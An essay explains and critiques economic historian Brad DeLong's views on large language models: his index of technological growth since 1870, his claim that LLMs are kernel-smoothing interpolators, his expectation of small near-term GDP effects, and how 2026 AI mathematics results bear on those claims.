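# Brad DeLong on large language models and AI-driven growth

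## Who DeLong is and where he places AI in the history of growth

J. Bradford DeLong is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes about artificial intelligence mostly in his newsletter, *Grasping Reality*, and approaches it through his main subject, how and when people stopped being poor. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1987, joined Berkeley in 1993 and became a full professor in 1997, according to *Sir John Hicks Memorial Lecture* (2026), the University of Oxford's notice for a lecture he gave that April. He also served in the US Treasury under President Clinton and, in the words of ProMarket's *Brad DeLong*, has been "too online since 1995".

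DeLong's best-known work is *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), an economic history of what he calls the long twentieth century, from 1870 to 2010. In his short summaries of the book, he compares the economy to a pie. After 1870, he says, people learned to bake one large enough for everybody, but then failed at slicing and enjoying it. He has also tried to build a chatbot that can answer readers' questions about the book, and one section of his newsletter follows the attempt. He named the chatbot SubTuringBradBot. He uses "SubTuring" to describe something that imitates a mind well enough to converse with but falls short of being one.

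Chatbots of this kind run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Economists who study how LLMs affect the economy mostly look at productivity and measured GDP. Productivity is output per hour worked, so if a team does in 35 hours what used to take it 40, its productivity has risen by a seventh. Measured GDP is the market value of final goods and services as national statisticians record it, and it leaves out most of what people get free. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, an invention like steam power or electricity that changes production across the whole economy, often over decades.

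### An index of useful knowledge

DeLong wants a single number for technology, by which he means the value of all the useful ideas about manipulating nature and organizing people that the world has put to work. Nobody can observe that directly. He infers it from two things historians can at least guess at, average income and the number of people alive. His formula, from the slides for a book talk, DeLong (2022), in *Slouching Towards Utopia*, is

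H = y × √P

where y is income per head, P is world population, and H equals 1 in 1870. In terms of growth rates, the index grows as fast as income per head plus half as fast as population.

DeLong's index includes population because land and other resources are limited. If twice as many people live equally well on the same planet, they must know more than their ancestors did. He gives population half weight, and defends that choice in his Oxford lecture, *Theories of Economic History III* (2026), by arguing against both no weight and full weight. Giving population no weight would mean that the number of people sharing the resources makes no difference. Giving it full weight would turn the index into total world income, and would imply that extra labor and brainpower produce nothing by themselves. So he takes the midpoint, and says he would love to adopt a better idea if anyone has one.

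He works through an example in the lecture. Between 70,000 BC and 3000 BC, the population grows from 5,000 to 45 million, while income falls from about $1,600 a year to $1,200 because early farmers lived worse than hunter-gatherers. Half the logarithm of the population increase is 4.55, and the logarithm of the income loss is 0.29. The difference, spread over 67,000 years, is a little over 0.006% a year, or less than 1% a century. He chooses to start from 5,000, the small group from whom most living people seem to descend, out of perhaps 400,000 in all the ancestral communities. Starting from 400,000 would cut the rate roughly in half, but it is almost nothing either way.

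In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a line-by-line commentary on the opening of his book, DeLong estimates that the index grew about 0.45% a year in the century before 1870 and 2.1% a year afterwards. The 2.1% rate is the number he most wants readers to remember. At that rate technology doubles every 33 years, compared with about 150 years at the earlier rate. Counting from 1870, the doublings fall in 1903, 1936, 1969 and 2002, and he associates each date with a different economy: industry and world trade, then mass production, then suburbs and mass consumption, then microelectronics.

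Average income grew more slowly than technology because population grew too. DeLong estimates that technology grew by a factor of 21.5 between 1870 and 2010, while population grew sixfold. He divides 21.5 by the square root of six to estimate that average income rose by a factor of 8.8. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, since growth of 2.1% a year for 140 years gives a factor of about 18, and 21.5 requires 2.2%.) The choice to give population a weight of one half matters more than that slip. With the same incomes and populations, a weight of zero would put technology growth since 1870 at about 1.6% a year, and a weight of one would put it at 2.8%. DeLong makes fun of the exercise himself. He cites John Maynard Keynes's warning against mock precision in such comparisons, then writes, "Keynes was right. I know he was right. I do it anyway."

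He has also kept adjusting it. The course notes in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026) list his recent rates, which determine the doubling times.

| Period | Growth of the index | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 800 | under 3% a century | over 2,300 years |
| 800–1600 | 8% a century | about 900 years |
| 1600–1775 | 20% a century | about 380 years |
| 1775–1875 | 80% a century | about 120 years |
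| Since 1875 | 2% a year | about 35 years |

The break has moved only trivially, from 1870 to 1875, but the century before it now looks faster. Growth of 80% a century is nearly 0.6% a year, so the growth rate jumps a bit more than threefold at the break, compared with well over fourfold in the book. This is still by far the largest acceleration in the table in percentage points, but its lead over the Industrial Revolution is somewhat smaller than before.

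### Why 1870, and what AI would have to do to match it

DeLong credits three institutions that arrived at about the same time: the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and full globalization. Laboratories made invention routine, corporations put inventions to use on a large scale, and world trade spread them. He admits that many historians would call the modern world close to inevitable once Britain had steam engines and textile machinery. He replies that, by the formula, if technology grows at 0.45% a year and population at 0.9%, half of population growth cancels all of the technology growth and the typical person gains nothing. Very cheap coal was also running out. Without the three institutions, he thinks, the world today might have five billion people living with roughly the technology of 1895.

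Ryan Avent, in *The two twentieth centuries*, argues against treating 1870 to 2010 as an economically coherent whole, and notes that most scholars put a clear break at 1914. His objection is to how the period is divided, so the acceleration in growth could be real even if he is right.

In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, DeLong presents AI as the latest in a series of economic transformations since 1870. Over a typical thirty years in that period, four fifths of the world economy becomes about 25% more productive and the remaining fifth becomes five times as productive, which together roughly doubles average productivity. The fifth that is transformed changes each generation, with some overlap. Today, he writes, the leading edge is in data centers and cognitive work, so the transformation is reaching people who live by their wits, himself included. He compares them to the stocking-makers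 who became the Luddites.

An AI industry that made a fifth of the economy five times as productive by the 2050s would greatly change the lives of the people in that fifth, but it would only keep the world on the growth path it has followed since 1870. By the book's numbers, a jump proportional to that of 1870 would raise growth from about 2% a year to nearly 10%, with technology doubling every seven years.

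The economist Tyler Cowen has used DeLong's history to argue against a prediction that AI will push US growth above 20% a year within a decade. In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, he points out that the fifty years after 1870 produced an entirely different world, yet the growth statistics for those years look mediocre. He suspects that the statistics miss something. DeLong is less suspicious of them. When Cowen asked him about this in Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress* (2022), DeLong said that big progress back then meant about 1.7% a year on his index from 1870 to 1913, four times the rate of the century before. If he is right, a technology can remake daily life without producing a spectacular growth rate. This doesn't rule out such a rate from AI, since the same history includes a fourfold acceleration that no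 one would have expected from the earlier record.

### Five magics and a possible sixth

DeLong has also asked whether AI belongs on a much shorter list, of the few basic abilities that made all the rest possible. The question came from the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued in *The Third Magic*, an essay from the end of 2022, that humanity had found two great tricks for gaining power over the world: history, the written record that lets knowledge accumulate, and science, which gets simple laws out of controlled experiments. Smith suggested that AI might be a third. Language, societies and economies have never yielded anything like Newton's laws, but a machine with enough data may be able to predict them anyway. In one of Smith's examples, a forecast of how fast a few city blocks will grow over ten years would be useful even with 30% or 40% accuracy, and it would need no theory of city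 blocks.

DeLong admired the essay but thought Smith had started counting too late. His own list, in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* (2025), has five entries before AI. The first is eyes, hands and brains, which let people plan and make tools. The second is language, which turns a band of fifty into what he calls an anthology intelligence, where the others soon learn what one member knows. The third is writing, which extends this sharing to people who are far away or dead. The fourth is gift exchange, the trading of favors that have to balance roughly over time. Its overgrown form is the market economy, and it lets people specialize. The fifth is science, in which he includes the unusual habit of prizing ideas because they are true, whether or not they help an elite stay in charge.

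DeLong sees AI as new because it can make predictions about unfamiliar cases without any law a person could read. A student can apply Newton's one-line law of gravitation to a planet Newton never saw. A machine-learning system can also handle cases it never saw, but it has no such law that anyone could write down. DeLong says this works because there is now enough data and computing power to compare a situation with similar ones along a vast number of dimensions at once. He grants that the brains of people and dogs may do the same thing.

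He still won't call it a sixth magic. He says computers are much less sophisticated than brains, and programmers may not do as well as evolution did. He also argues that people thinking together are already a superintelligence, which AI makes more capable without obviously changing what it is. The first five all changed the world, he writes, and AI is "not yet proven" to do the same. Most of this dates from his first reply to Smith, around the start of 2023. He reposted it in October 2025 with a new introduction, where he says AI is as likely to be "a wishful mnemonic" as a real sixth magic. There he advises using AI where feedback is quick and mistakes stay local, and insisting on theory or rigorous trials where failure would be catastrophic.

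"Not yet proven" is a weak verdict, but probably an appropriate one for something so young. DeLong never says what would count as proof, and his own index suggests that proof can take a very long time. He dates the scientific habit of mind to the seventeenth century and the Royal Society, but the index then grew only 20% a century until 1775, so anyone judging science in 1700 by its effect on growth would also have called it unproven.

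### The optimist of 2002

DeLong's record suggests that his views on AI don't come from temperament. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, a paper for a conference in April 2002, DeLong (2003) was very optimistic about information technology. US productivity had grown 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then 1.3% until 1995, then 2.8% again, and nearly everyone credited computers and communications for the recovery. DeLong expected productivity to grow as fast or faster over the next ten years or so.

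DeLong noted that businesses were spending about 6% of GDP on information technology, and that its price was falling by at least 10% a year. Making the equipment more cheaply therefore added 0.6 percentage points a year to growth (6% of 10%). The same budget also bought more equipment each year for the rest of the economy to use, which he estimated added about 1.2 points more. The total, 1.8 points, was larger than the speedup he was trying to explain. He then listed four reasons why even this might be too low. One came from the economic historian Paul David, who held that the second and larger payoff from a general-purpose technology begins only once nearly everybody has it and has learned to use it well. The only danger DeLong could think of was that governments would fail to set up proper rules for the new markets. Econlib (2003) also quotes him expecting biotechnology and information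 technology together to add 2% a year to growth.

DeLong's forecast held up for a few years and then failed. Real GDP per head grew 2.3% a year from 1996 to 2006 but only 0.6% a year over the following decade, according to figures from *Slouching Towards Utopia* that appear in Christopher Wink's notes on the book. These figures are not a clean test of what computers did, because GDP per head differs from output per hour and the slow decade includes the 2008 financial crisis. But DeLong had called growth like that of the late 1990s a lower bound for reasonable forecasts, and he has not tried to defend the claim. In *The Unwritten Final Chapter of Slouching Towards Utopia* (2023), he writes that the engine of growth "began to misfire" in the first decade of the 2000s.

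### Three separate claims about AI

DeLong currently makes three main claims about AI. First, LLMs are very powerful statistical interpolators rather than minds. They estimate the answer to a new case from the answers to similar known ones. Second, they will add little to measured GDP for years, while giving their users a good deal of benefit that nobody pays for. Third, he thinks the companies building data centers are mostly dominant platforms, such as those in search and social networking, spending to protect the profits they already have. He expects many of the resulting products to be poor businesses, but in a December 2025 post on *DeLong's Grasping Reality* he also predicts that the spending will leave a lot of useful things behind.

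He often makes all three claims together, but none depends on the others. Steam engines transformed GDP without having minds, so LLMs could do nothing but interpolate and still be worth trillions. A machine that really thought might barely show up in the statistics for a decade if firms were slow to reorganize around it, or if its owners gave most of its work away. A frightened monopolist could be spending purely to defend itself, and the technology could still turn out to be worth the full investment.

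## Why he calls LLMs autocomplete, and how the argument has held up

The claim that LLMs only interpolate first appeared in a half-joking list. In *Where Asymptote?*, a post from 2023, DeLong named seven things that people were calling AI. One was a new way to separate venture capitalists from their money and another was the latest American religious cult, but top of the list was "Auto-complete for everything on 'roids". He set out the full argument in two posts of 2025, *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* in April and *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* in June. (MAMLM is his abbreviation for "modern advanced machine-learning model", a class that also includes ad targeting and weather forecasting.)

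### From word sequences to next words

DeLong starts from the "function machines" of third-grade math, where something goes in and something else comes out. An LLM takes in a sequence of words and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The program uses those probabilities to draw one at random, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it has an answer.

The training data contains a huge number of word sequences, each with the word that came next, but almost never the exact sequence a user has just typed. DeLong puts the number of coherent fifteen-word English sentences at more than a thousand billion billion, and there are even more possibilities for longer prompts. Since the program can't look the answer up, he says, it can take the sequences in its training data that are close to the prompt and average the ways people continued them. An LLM is also far too small to store its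 training data, so it has to work from a compressed and smoothed version.

DeLong concludes that more data and computing power let LLMs interpolate more finely, but he thinks it highly likely that this "will have limits rather than grow to the sky". He also concludes that their output is a summary of what people typically say in similar situations, which he doesn't count as thinking. By June he saw no reason to rank LLMs above the spreadsheet.

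As evidence of LLMs' limits, DeLong quoted the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka on the muted reception of two big new models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4. But Raschka added that OpenAI's o3 model showed there was considerable room for improvement through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). DeLong gave little weight to this second point, which has held up better than the first.

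### Shalizi's weighted averages

The technical core comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In notes that he has kept updating, Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, explains that "attention", a key step inside an LLM, is a reinvention of kernel smoothing, which two statisticians came up with independently in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown value from known ones and gives the most weight to the most similar cases:

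estimate for x₀ = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σ K(xᵢ, x₀)

Each xᵢ is a known case, yᵢ is its value, and K measures how similar that case is to the new case, x₀. Suppose three apartments rent for $1,000, $1,200 and $1,500, and their similarity scores with a fourth are 5, 3 and 2. The fourth apartment's estimated rent is (5,000 + 3,600 + 3,000) / 10, or $1,160. In an LLM, the cases are lists of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and training determines the similarity measure.

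DeLong's version differs slightly from Shalizi's. Shalizi describes smoothing over the words of the current prompt, so that each word's numbers shift according to the words before it, rather than smoothing over passages in the training data. The output then goes through a small neural network, and the model repeats both steps many times. DeLong quotes a simpler sketch from the same notes, in which the program finds contexts in the training data that resemble the present one. Shalizi lists the problems with that sketch immediately below it. One is that the model doesn't keep its training data, which DeLong addresses by talking about compression. Another is that the sketch doesn't define "similar", and DeLong doesn't really define it either.

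### Steering towards good text

If an LLM imitates the text nearest to the prompt, users need to write prompts that are close to good text. DeLong describes the training data as internet dreck with veins of gold. Much of the text on programming is good, because very few people post faulty programs as a joke.

He explains three common techniques this way. Prompt engineering means looking for extra words that move a question towards passages by informed people. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a chosen set of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, which achieves much of the same effect automatically. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people judge the model's answers and developers train it towards the ones those people prefer. DeLong sees this as changing how distance is measured, so that passages with false or confusing continuations end up far away from everything.

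This is the most useful part of his account because it explains why the same model can write decent code but botch a list of references, and what users can do about it.

### A duke, a space opera and seven knights

His neatest example comes from an older piece, DeLong (2023), *Are There Any Full Turing-Class Entities in the House?*, which reports that GPT-4 would readily produce "Louis Philippe, duc d'Orléans (1640-1701)". No such person existed. The dates belong to Philippe, duc d'Orléans, the brother of Louis XIV, while Louis Philippe was the name of several later dukes. Both "Louis Philippe, duc d'Orléans" and "Philippe, duc d'Orléans (1640-1701)" are common in the training data, and they share the words "Philippe, duc d'Orléans". The title is a likely continuation of "Louis Philippe", and the dates are a likely continuation of "Philippe, duc d'Orléans", so choosing a likely continuation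 at each step can combine one man's name with another's dates.

DeLong went further and said that LLMs cannot reason about abstract concepts at all. He wrote that he would be excited if GPT-4 had built internal representations in which applying "son" twice gives "grandson", but that there was "absolutely no evidence anywhere" of this. Blending members of the Orléans family into one duke is not enough to show that LLMs can't reason abstractly. Students mix up the family too, and a program could have a working concept of a grandson and still get dates wrong.

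In *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT*, apparently from spring 2025, DeLong asked ChatGPT about a new series of space operas, and it invented the plot and all three titles. This is the expected result if ChatGPT works by interpolation, because there was very little text about the series to interpolate from.

His example from February 2026 fits less well. In *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*, DeLong (2026) asked ChatGPT to name the seven champions on the hero's side of a trial by combat in the novella *The Hedge Knight*. He counted nine failures in a row. When he typed in the right list, ChatGPT told him that he was close but wrong. DeLong notes that the training data must contain many copies of the right list and few wrong ones. An engine that averages nearby text should do well there. Compression may have blurred the names, and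 once a wrong list was in the conversation, attention would have mixed it into every later answer. But both explanations depend on details of how LLMs work that "it averages similar text" leaves out. DeLong ended the post by saying that his whole picture "may well be in error".

### Objections

Calling an LLM a function implies no limit on what it can do. A calculator is a function from keystrokes to numbers, and in the same sense a physicist who answers letters is a function from letters to replies. Shalizi points out that even a simple neural network can approximate any reasonable smooth function as closely as anyone likes if it is big enough.

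The argument rests on interpolation, so it depends on what counts as close. The questions closest in spelling to "Is 7,919 a prime number?" include those about 7,918 and 7,920, and the answer to both is no, but 7,919 is prime. A model could get such questions right by interpolating only if its measure of closeness put primes near each other, and a model with that measure would already have done the arithmetic. Once training can shape the measure in any way that helps, saying that a model interpolates doesn't rule out much about what it can do.

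A reader's comment under *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* makes a related objection. People write with some picture of the world in their heads, so a program that has to predict their words does best if it recovers that picture. The commenter also cites a recent proof that a system can stay reliable beyond the data it learned from only if it has learned a good model of causes. The proof doesn't establish whether any particular LLM has learned one. The commenter grants that learning causes is much harder than learning patterns, and sometimes impossible without experiments.

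Shalizi gives a reason for doubt on the other side. His example is a stream of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict it, you only need to remember whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. An LLM uses only a fixed number of past symbols, so in Shalizi's view it can only add special rules for longer and longer runs. He says he has no idea what this means in practice. It may not matter much, because a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each symbol can use its last note to work out the next one, and many models now write out their working before they answer.

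Developers have also stopped relying on imitation alone. In *Talking with Azeem Azhar*, Azhar, a technology analyst, told Paul Krugman that for the past year and a half or so, AI companies had been training models on tasks as well as text, with a reward for success. If the task is to write a program that passes a test, the reward depends on whether the program passes, not on what a typical person on the internet would have written. DeLong's account of human feedback doesn't really cover this. A model trained this way starts from human text, but training can then push it towards methods that are rare or absent in that text.

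DeLong openly admits his difficulty with the theory. In June 2025 he wrote that LLMs do things his intuition says they "should not be able to do half as well as they do". In the space-opera post he said that interpolation this good, from data this sparse, "profoundly breaks my brain". Shalizi has a similar reaction, and points out that able people worked on kernel methods for years without getting close to what LLMs do. This weakens DeLong's argument, because if interpolation as he understands it should give results less than half as good, it is a poor guide to how good the results will get.

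### A bot, a grocery list and a parrot

DeLong's tone changed during 2026, partly because his own chatbot started working. SubTuringBradBot answers from a database of questions and answers built from his writings, with the LLM as a thin conversational layer on top. In May, in *Well! I Am Finally Optimistic About the SubTuringBradBot Project!*, he asked it about the Marshall Plan, and it summarized his views well, named four of his pieces as sources, and identified one point as its own inference. He now recommends it for students' first questions, though it isn't reliable at everything. DeLong (2026), in *Standing Up SubTuringBradBot for First-Line Substantive Office Hours*, wonders how to get across to it the difference between running a command and describing what the result would have been.

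In the optimistic post, DeLong also complains about waste. He asked an LLM on his own computer, "What is on the grocery list?" The machine ran at full power for three minutes, using 7 watt-hours at 140 watts, to do what a one-line command does almost instantly. He estimates that glancing at the list on the refrigerator takes 1% of a 50-watt brain for one second, which is about 50,000 times less energy. For a top model in a data center, he guesses that the ratio is a million, but he has no measurement to support this. The comparison with the command is also a little unfair, since the command works only for people who know it, while the LLM accepts the request in any wording. The example is a good argument against using an LLM to fetch a grocery list, but it has no bearing on whether LLMs think.

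Critics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without understanding them. DeLong had used an LLM to work through a difficult sentence of Cicero, and a reader remarked that a parrot that teaches you Latin does something the metaphor was meant to rule out. In June, DeLong (2026) conceded the point in *Stochastic Parrots & Subturing Minds*, but added that books teach Latin too. He argued that there is no mind in the marks on a page, and that the reader builds an imitation of the author and argues with it.

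Shalizi has moved in a similar direction. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Shalizi argue that an LLM puts its users into a relationship with the people who wrote the training text, though users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine. The comparison with books holds only partly, because an LLM produces a reply when DeLong asks it a new question, whereas a reader with a new question for a book has to make up the author's reply.

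By August he was asking which uses of LLMs are worth having. DeLong (2026), in *Exploring Truly Useful Use Cases for "AI"?*, says that agents, which are LLMs set up to use tools and take many steps towards a goal, can be "Clever Hanses at scale". Clever Hans was a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. It was actually watching people's faces and posture, which unintentionally showed when it had reached the right number and should stop. In February DeLong had used the horse to insult people who mistake a chatbot for a colleague. He now accepts that a thousand such horses can get a lot done if something rewards the successes and drops the failures. He guesses that all the real uses of LLMs have output that takes very little effort to check.

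The account of his views ends in August. On August 21 he was comparing four LLMs on his laptop, according to the summary of *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM*.

### The proofs of 2026

In September OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours rewriting it for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Along the way, nearly 100 agents settled a similar question for fluids without viscosity in about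 50 hours.

Two earlier results, from before the end of August, used less machinery. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and an AI-assisted search found a quick-to-check counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

These results count against the early ceiling that DeLong expected. He never said where the ceiling was, so nobody can strictly refute that prediction. But in spring 2025 he called LLMs hopeless at questions with "a more-than-trivial single right answer", and awful at anything beyond the edge of their training data. Navier–Stokes had a single, far from trivial right answer that no published text contained.

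There is some dispute about what was in the training data. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in a link post on *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies seeing the work. It says anonymized data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also says that the pair had solved a different problem and that the proofs differ a good deal.

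A defender of the interpolation argument could say that the models recombine known ideas. Schneier (2026) said roughly this in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published in August, before the Navier–Stokes proof. The unit distance result, for instance, used tools from algebraic number theory that an expert in that field could probably have applied if one had thought to try. Schneier calls this kind of recombination a form of creativity. If interpolation now includes finding the one idea from a distant field that solves an 80-year-old problem, it also includes a lot of what good mathematicians do.

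None of this shows whether the systems understand anything, because Lean checks only that a proof is correct, not how the prover found it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." DeLong's 2023 test is still a better way than any theorem to find out whether an LLM has concepts. It involves looking inside the model for something that works like "son of" and checking whether the model uses it.

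### Is it all cheap checking?

Mathematics looks like a perfect case for DeLong's August test, because the agents tried many things and a machine could check whether the final answer was right.

But easy checking is only part of the explanation, because something still has to produce an answer worth checking. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes. Even if each token were a whole word, that would make about nine billion fifteen-word sentences, or fewer than one in a hundred billion of the possible sentences in DeLong's own estimate, which is far too few for blind trial and error to work. OpenAI says the Lean version came after the proof, so the agents must have had some way to tell promising ideas from bad ones before then. Staff helped by moving agents onto the problem and passing insights between groups.

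Clever Hans also needed somebody nearby who knew the answer. Nobody at OpenAI knew whether fluids always stay smooth, and the company had some groups of agents try to prove that they do and others try to prove that they don't.

Checking hasn't always been easy in mathematics, either. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard in June to grade AI answers to ten hard problems, and seven of the ten passed. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says that writing proofs for a program like Lean was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. A model did it for Navier–Stokes in 17 hours. So DeLong's test is a good guide to where LLMs are useful today but not to their eventual limits, since AI is itself making more things easy to check.

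That hasn't happened everywhere. In the August post, DeLong had an LLM explain how it would complete a sentence about Richard III's defeat at Bosworth. He thought the explanation described the mechanism correctly. The explanation also gave a 55% probability for the word "defeated", a number the LLM later described as made up.

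## Why he expects little effect on measured GDP

DeLong's second claim doesn't depend on his being right about interpolation, because he thinks very important technologies can take decades to show up in GDP. He gave his reasons in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, published in June 2025 on the same day as *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*. He was replying to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who had cited a Census survey in which 9% of firms reported using AI and said the rising trend made faster productivity growth more likely over the coming quarters. DeLong expected a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run. He did expect users to gain, though he called AI "a very substantial boon" in one post and its effect on welfare "limited" in the other.

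### Electric motors in steam-age factories

DeLong draws on Paul David's study of electrification. Inventors had the dynamo by the 1870s, but American factories took almost half a century to get the full benefit. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the work. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the surge in productivity came only in the late 1990s.

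Some lenders use AI to check loan documents, which saves time and money but leaves the rest of the process as it was. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares this to putting a new motor in an unchanged factory.

Surveys suggest that many firms don't use AI yet. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, by the Census Bureau's count. McKinsey found 88%, but its sample included many large corporations. Half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. In a survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller.

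The history is a good reason to expect some delay, but it is little help in estimating how long. A half-century delay starting with the release of ChatGPT would end in the 2070s. Daly counts from much earlier, starting with the physics of the 1830s for electricity and the first computers and neural networks of the 1940s and 1950s for AI. By that count, AI is already well into the delay. Factories also needed a power grid and new machinery to use electricity, whereas an office worker can open an LLM on a computer the firm already owns. That should speed up adoption, though not necessarily the reorganization that has to follow.

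### Amazon's extra programmers

Even a real improvement may not raise recorded productivity. DeLong's example is Amazon, which now needs a website, a warehouse, a truck and people to run them. In future it will also need an LLM, server farms and AI programmers to sell the same product. Suppose 1,000 parcels take 100 hours of work today and 110 hours with the AI staff. Recorded output would fall from 10 parcels an hour to about 9.1. Customers would be better off because they could ask for what they want in ordinary language, but they wouldn't pay extra for that. DeLong says the decline will appear in the statistics even though it isn't real.

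DeLong sees three ways recorded productivity could rise. Firms could need fewer workers for the same job, avoid rehiring them to deal with a flood of AI-written text, or find new things that people will pay for. He expects this to take quite a while by the standards of financial markets.

The Amazon example works only if AI brings in no extra sales and saves no labor elsewhere in the company, which is a lot to assume. It also shows a fall in output per hour rather than in GDP. Servers count as investment, so buying them can raise GDP in the year of purchase even if they make retailing look less efficient.

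*Import AI 459* summarizes a different measurement argument from Anton Korinek and other economists, who say that spending greatly understates growth in AI output because prices are falling so fast. US spending on computing for AI rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, while they estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew about 24-fold over the same period. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI fell by about 90%. A 24-fold increase in output does not mean a 24-fold increase in benefit, though, because someone who gets 24 drafts of an email still sends only one.

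### Three times as much to read

DeLong proposes a "Silicon Law of Attention Conservation" for office work. If a tool lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone also has three times as much to read. He says people save time only if they used to spend more than three quarters of their time writing.

Let w be the share of the day someone spends writing, with the rest spent reading. Writing now takes a third as long and reading takes three times as long, so a day's work takes

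w/3 + 3(1 − w)

days. This is less than 1 only if w is more than 3/4. A person who writes for 90% of the day finishes in 60% of the time, while one who divides the day equally needs 167%. For a tool that makes writing n times as fast, the threshold is n/(n + 1). A tenfold speedup would therefore help only people who spend more than ten elevenths of their time writing.

The calculation can't hold for everyone at once. The first term describes people who write the same amount as before and finish early, but the second applies only if everyone else writes three times as much. If everybody wrote the same amount as before, there would be nothing extra to read. If everybody wrote three times as much, nobody would save any writing time, and the effect on productivity would depend on what the extra text was worth.

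Above all, the law depends on people having to read everything they receive. If the volume of text triples, someone who reads only the best third spends no more time reading than before, and probably reads better things. DeLong makes this point about culture, where he expects even a slightly effective filter to greatly improve people's experiences. Filtering is harder at work, because a skipped email may contain a deadline.

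LLMs can also help with reading, but not always reliably. A commenter under DeLong's *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* let Adobe's software summarize their own draft of almost eight pages. The summary was mostly good but got one key idea wrong, and a reader who hadn't seen the paper could not have known which. If summaries need that much checking, DeLong's law is closer to the truth for documents where mistakes matter.

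### Acemoglu's 1%

For a number, DeLong turns to Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add roughly 1% to US GDP in total over ten years, or about 0.1% a year. DeLong compares that to the internet's contribution in its first decade. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

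How much automating a task adds to GDP depends on the task's share of the economy's costs and how much automation saves. DeLong puts the tasks that existing AI could profitably automate at about 5% of those costs. For GDP to rise by 1%, the average saving on these tasks has to be about 20%, since 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or a little less if some of the extra GDP comes from additional investment. Even if AI did all these tasks for nothing, the gain would be only about 5%.

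The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but both inputs describe the AI of the time. If AI could profitably do 20% of tasks and save 40% on each, the same formula would give 8%. Costs and abilities have changed since Acemoglu wrote. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, and evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, because it counts only savings on work that people already do. DeLong acknowledges part of this, since he endorsed the figure for "current-generation AI" and said that larger transformations were speculative but might come in time.

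### The spreadsheet and the physicist

DeLong also compares LLMs to the spreadsheet. He ranks them at about that level and "far below" the microprocessor, because he sees them as a way to search stores of information in ordinary language. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, had suggested in 2025 that LLMs might turn out to be "along the lines of the microprocessor". This was the milder of his two scenarios, and the other was superintelligence. DeLong called that framing crazy, though he admitted he was in a small minority among the people he talks to in Berkeley and online. He also pointed out that even a modest effect would be huge in absolute terms, because the economy is so large.

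DeLong's ranking of the spreadsheet, the microprocessor and the LLM is a judgment, since he doesn't measure their effects. He based it on what he thought LLMs could do in June 2025. A better search tool belongs near the spreadsheet, but that ranking is harder to justify for a program that can write and test other programs.

In *Rashomon-AI* (2026), DeLong describes how Chad Orzel, a physicist who is comfortable with code and has little patience for hype, tried to get an AI system to organize about 150 rows of survey responses about a series of talks. At first it invented names and comments. A later attempt worked fairly quickly, but Orzel didn't find it revolutionary. The other tasks he considered giving to AI were administrative jobs such as budgeting, which come up rarely and have to be right, so checking the AI's numbers would take almost as long as producing them.

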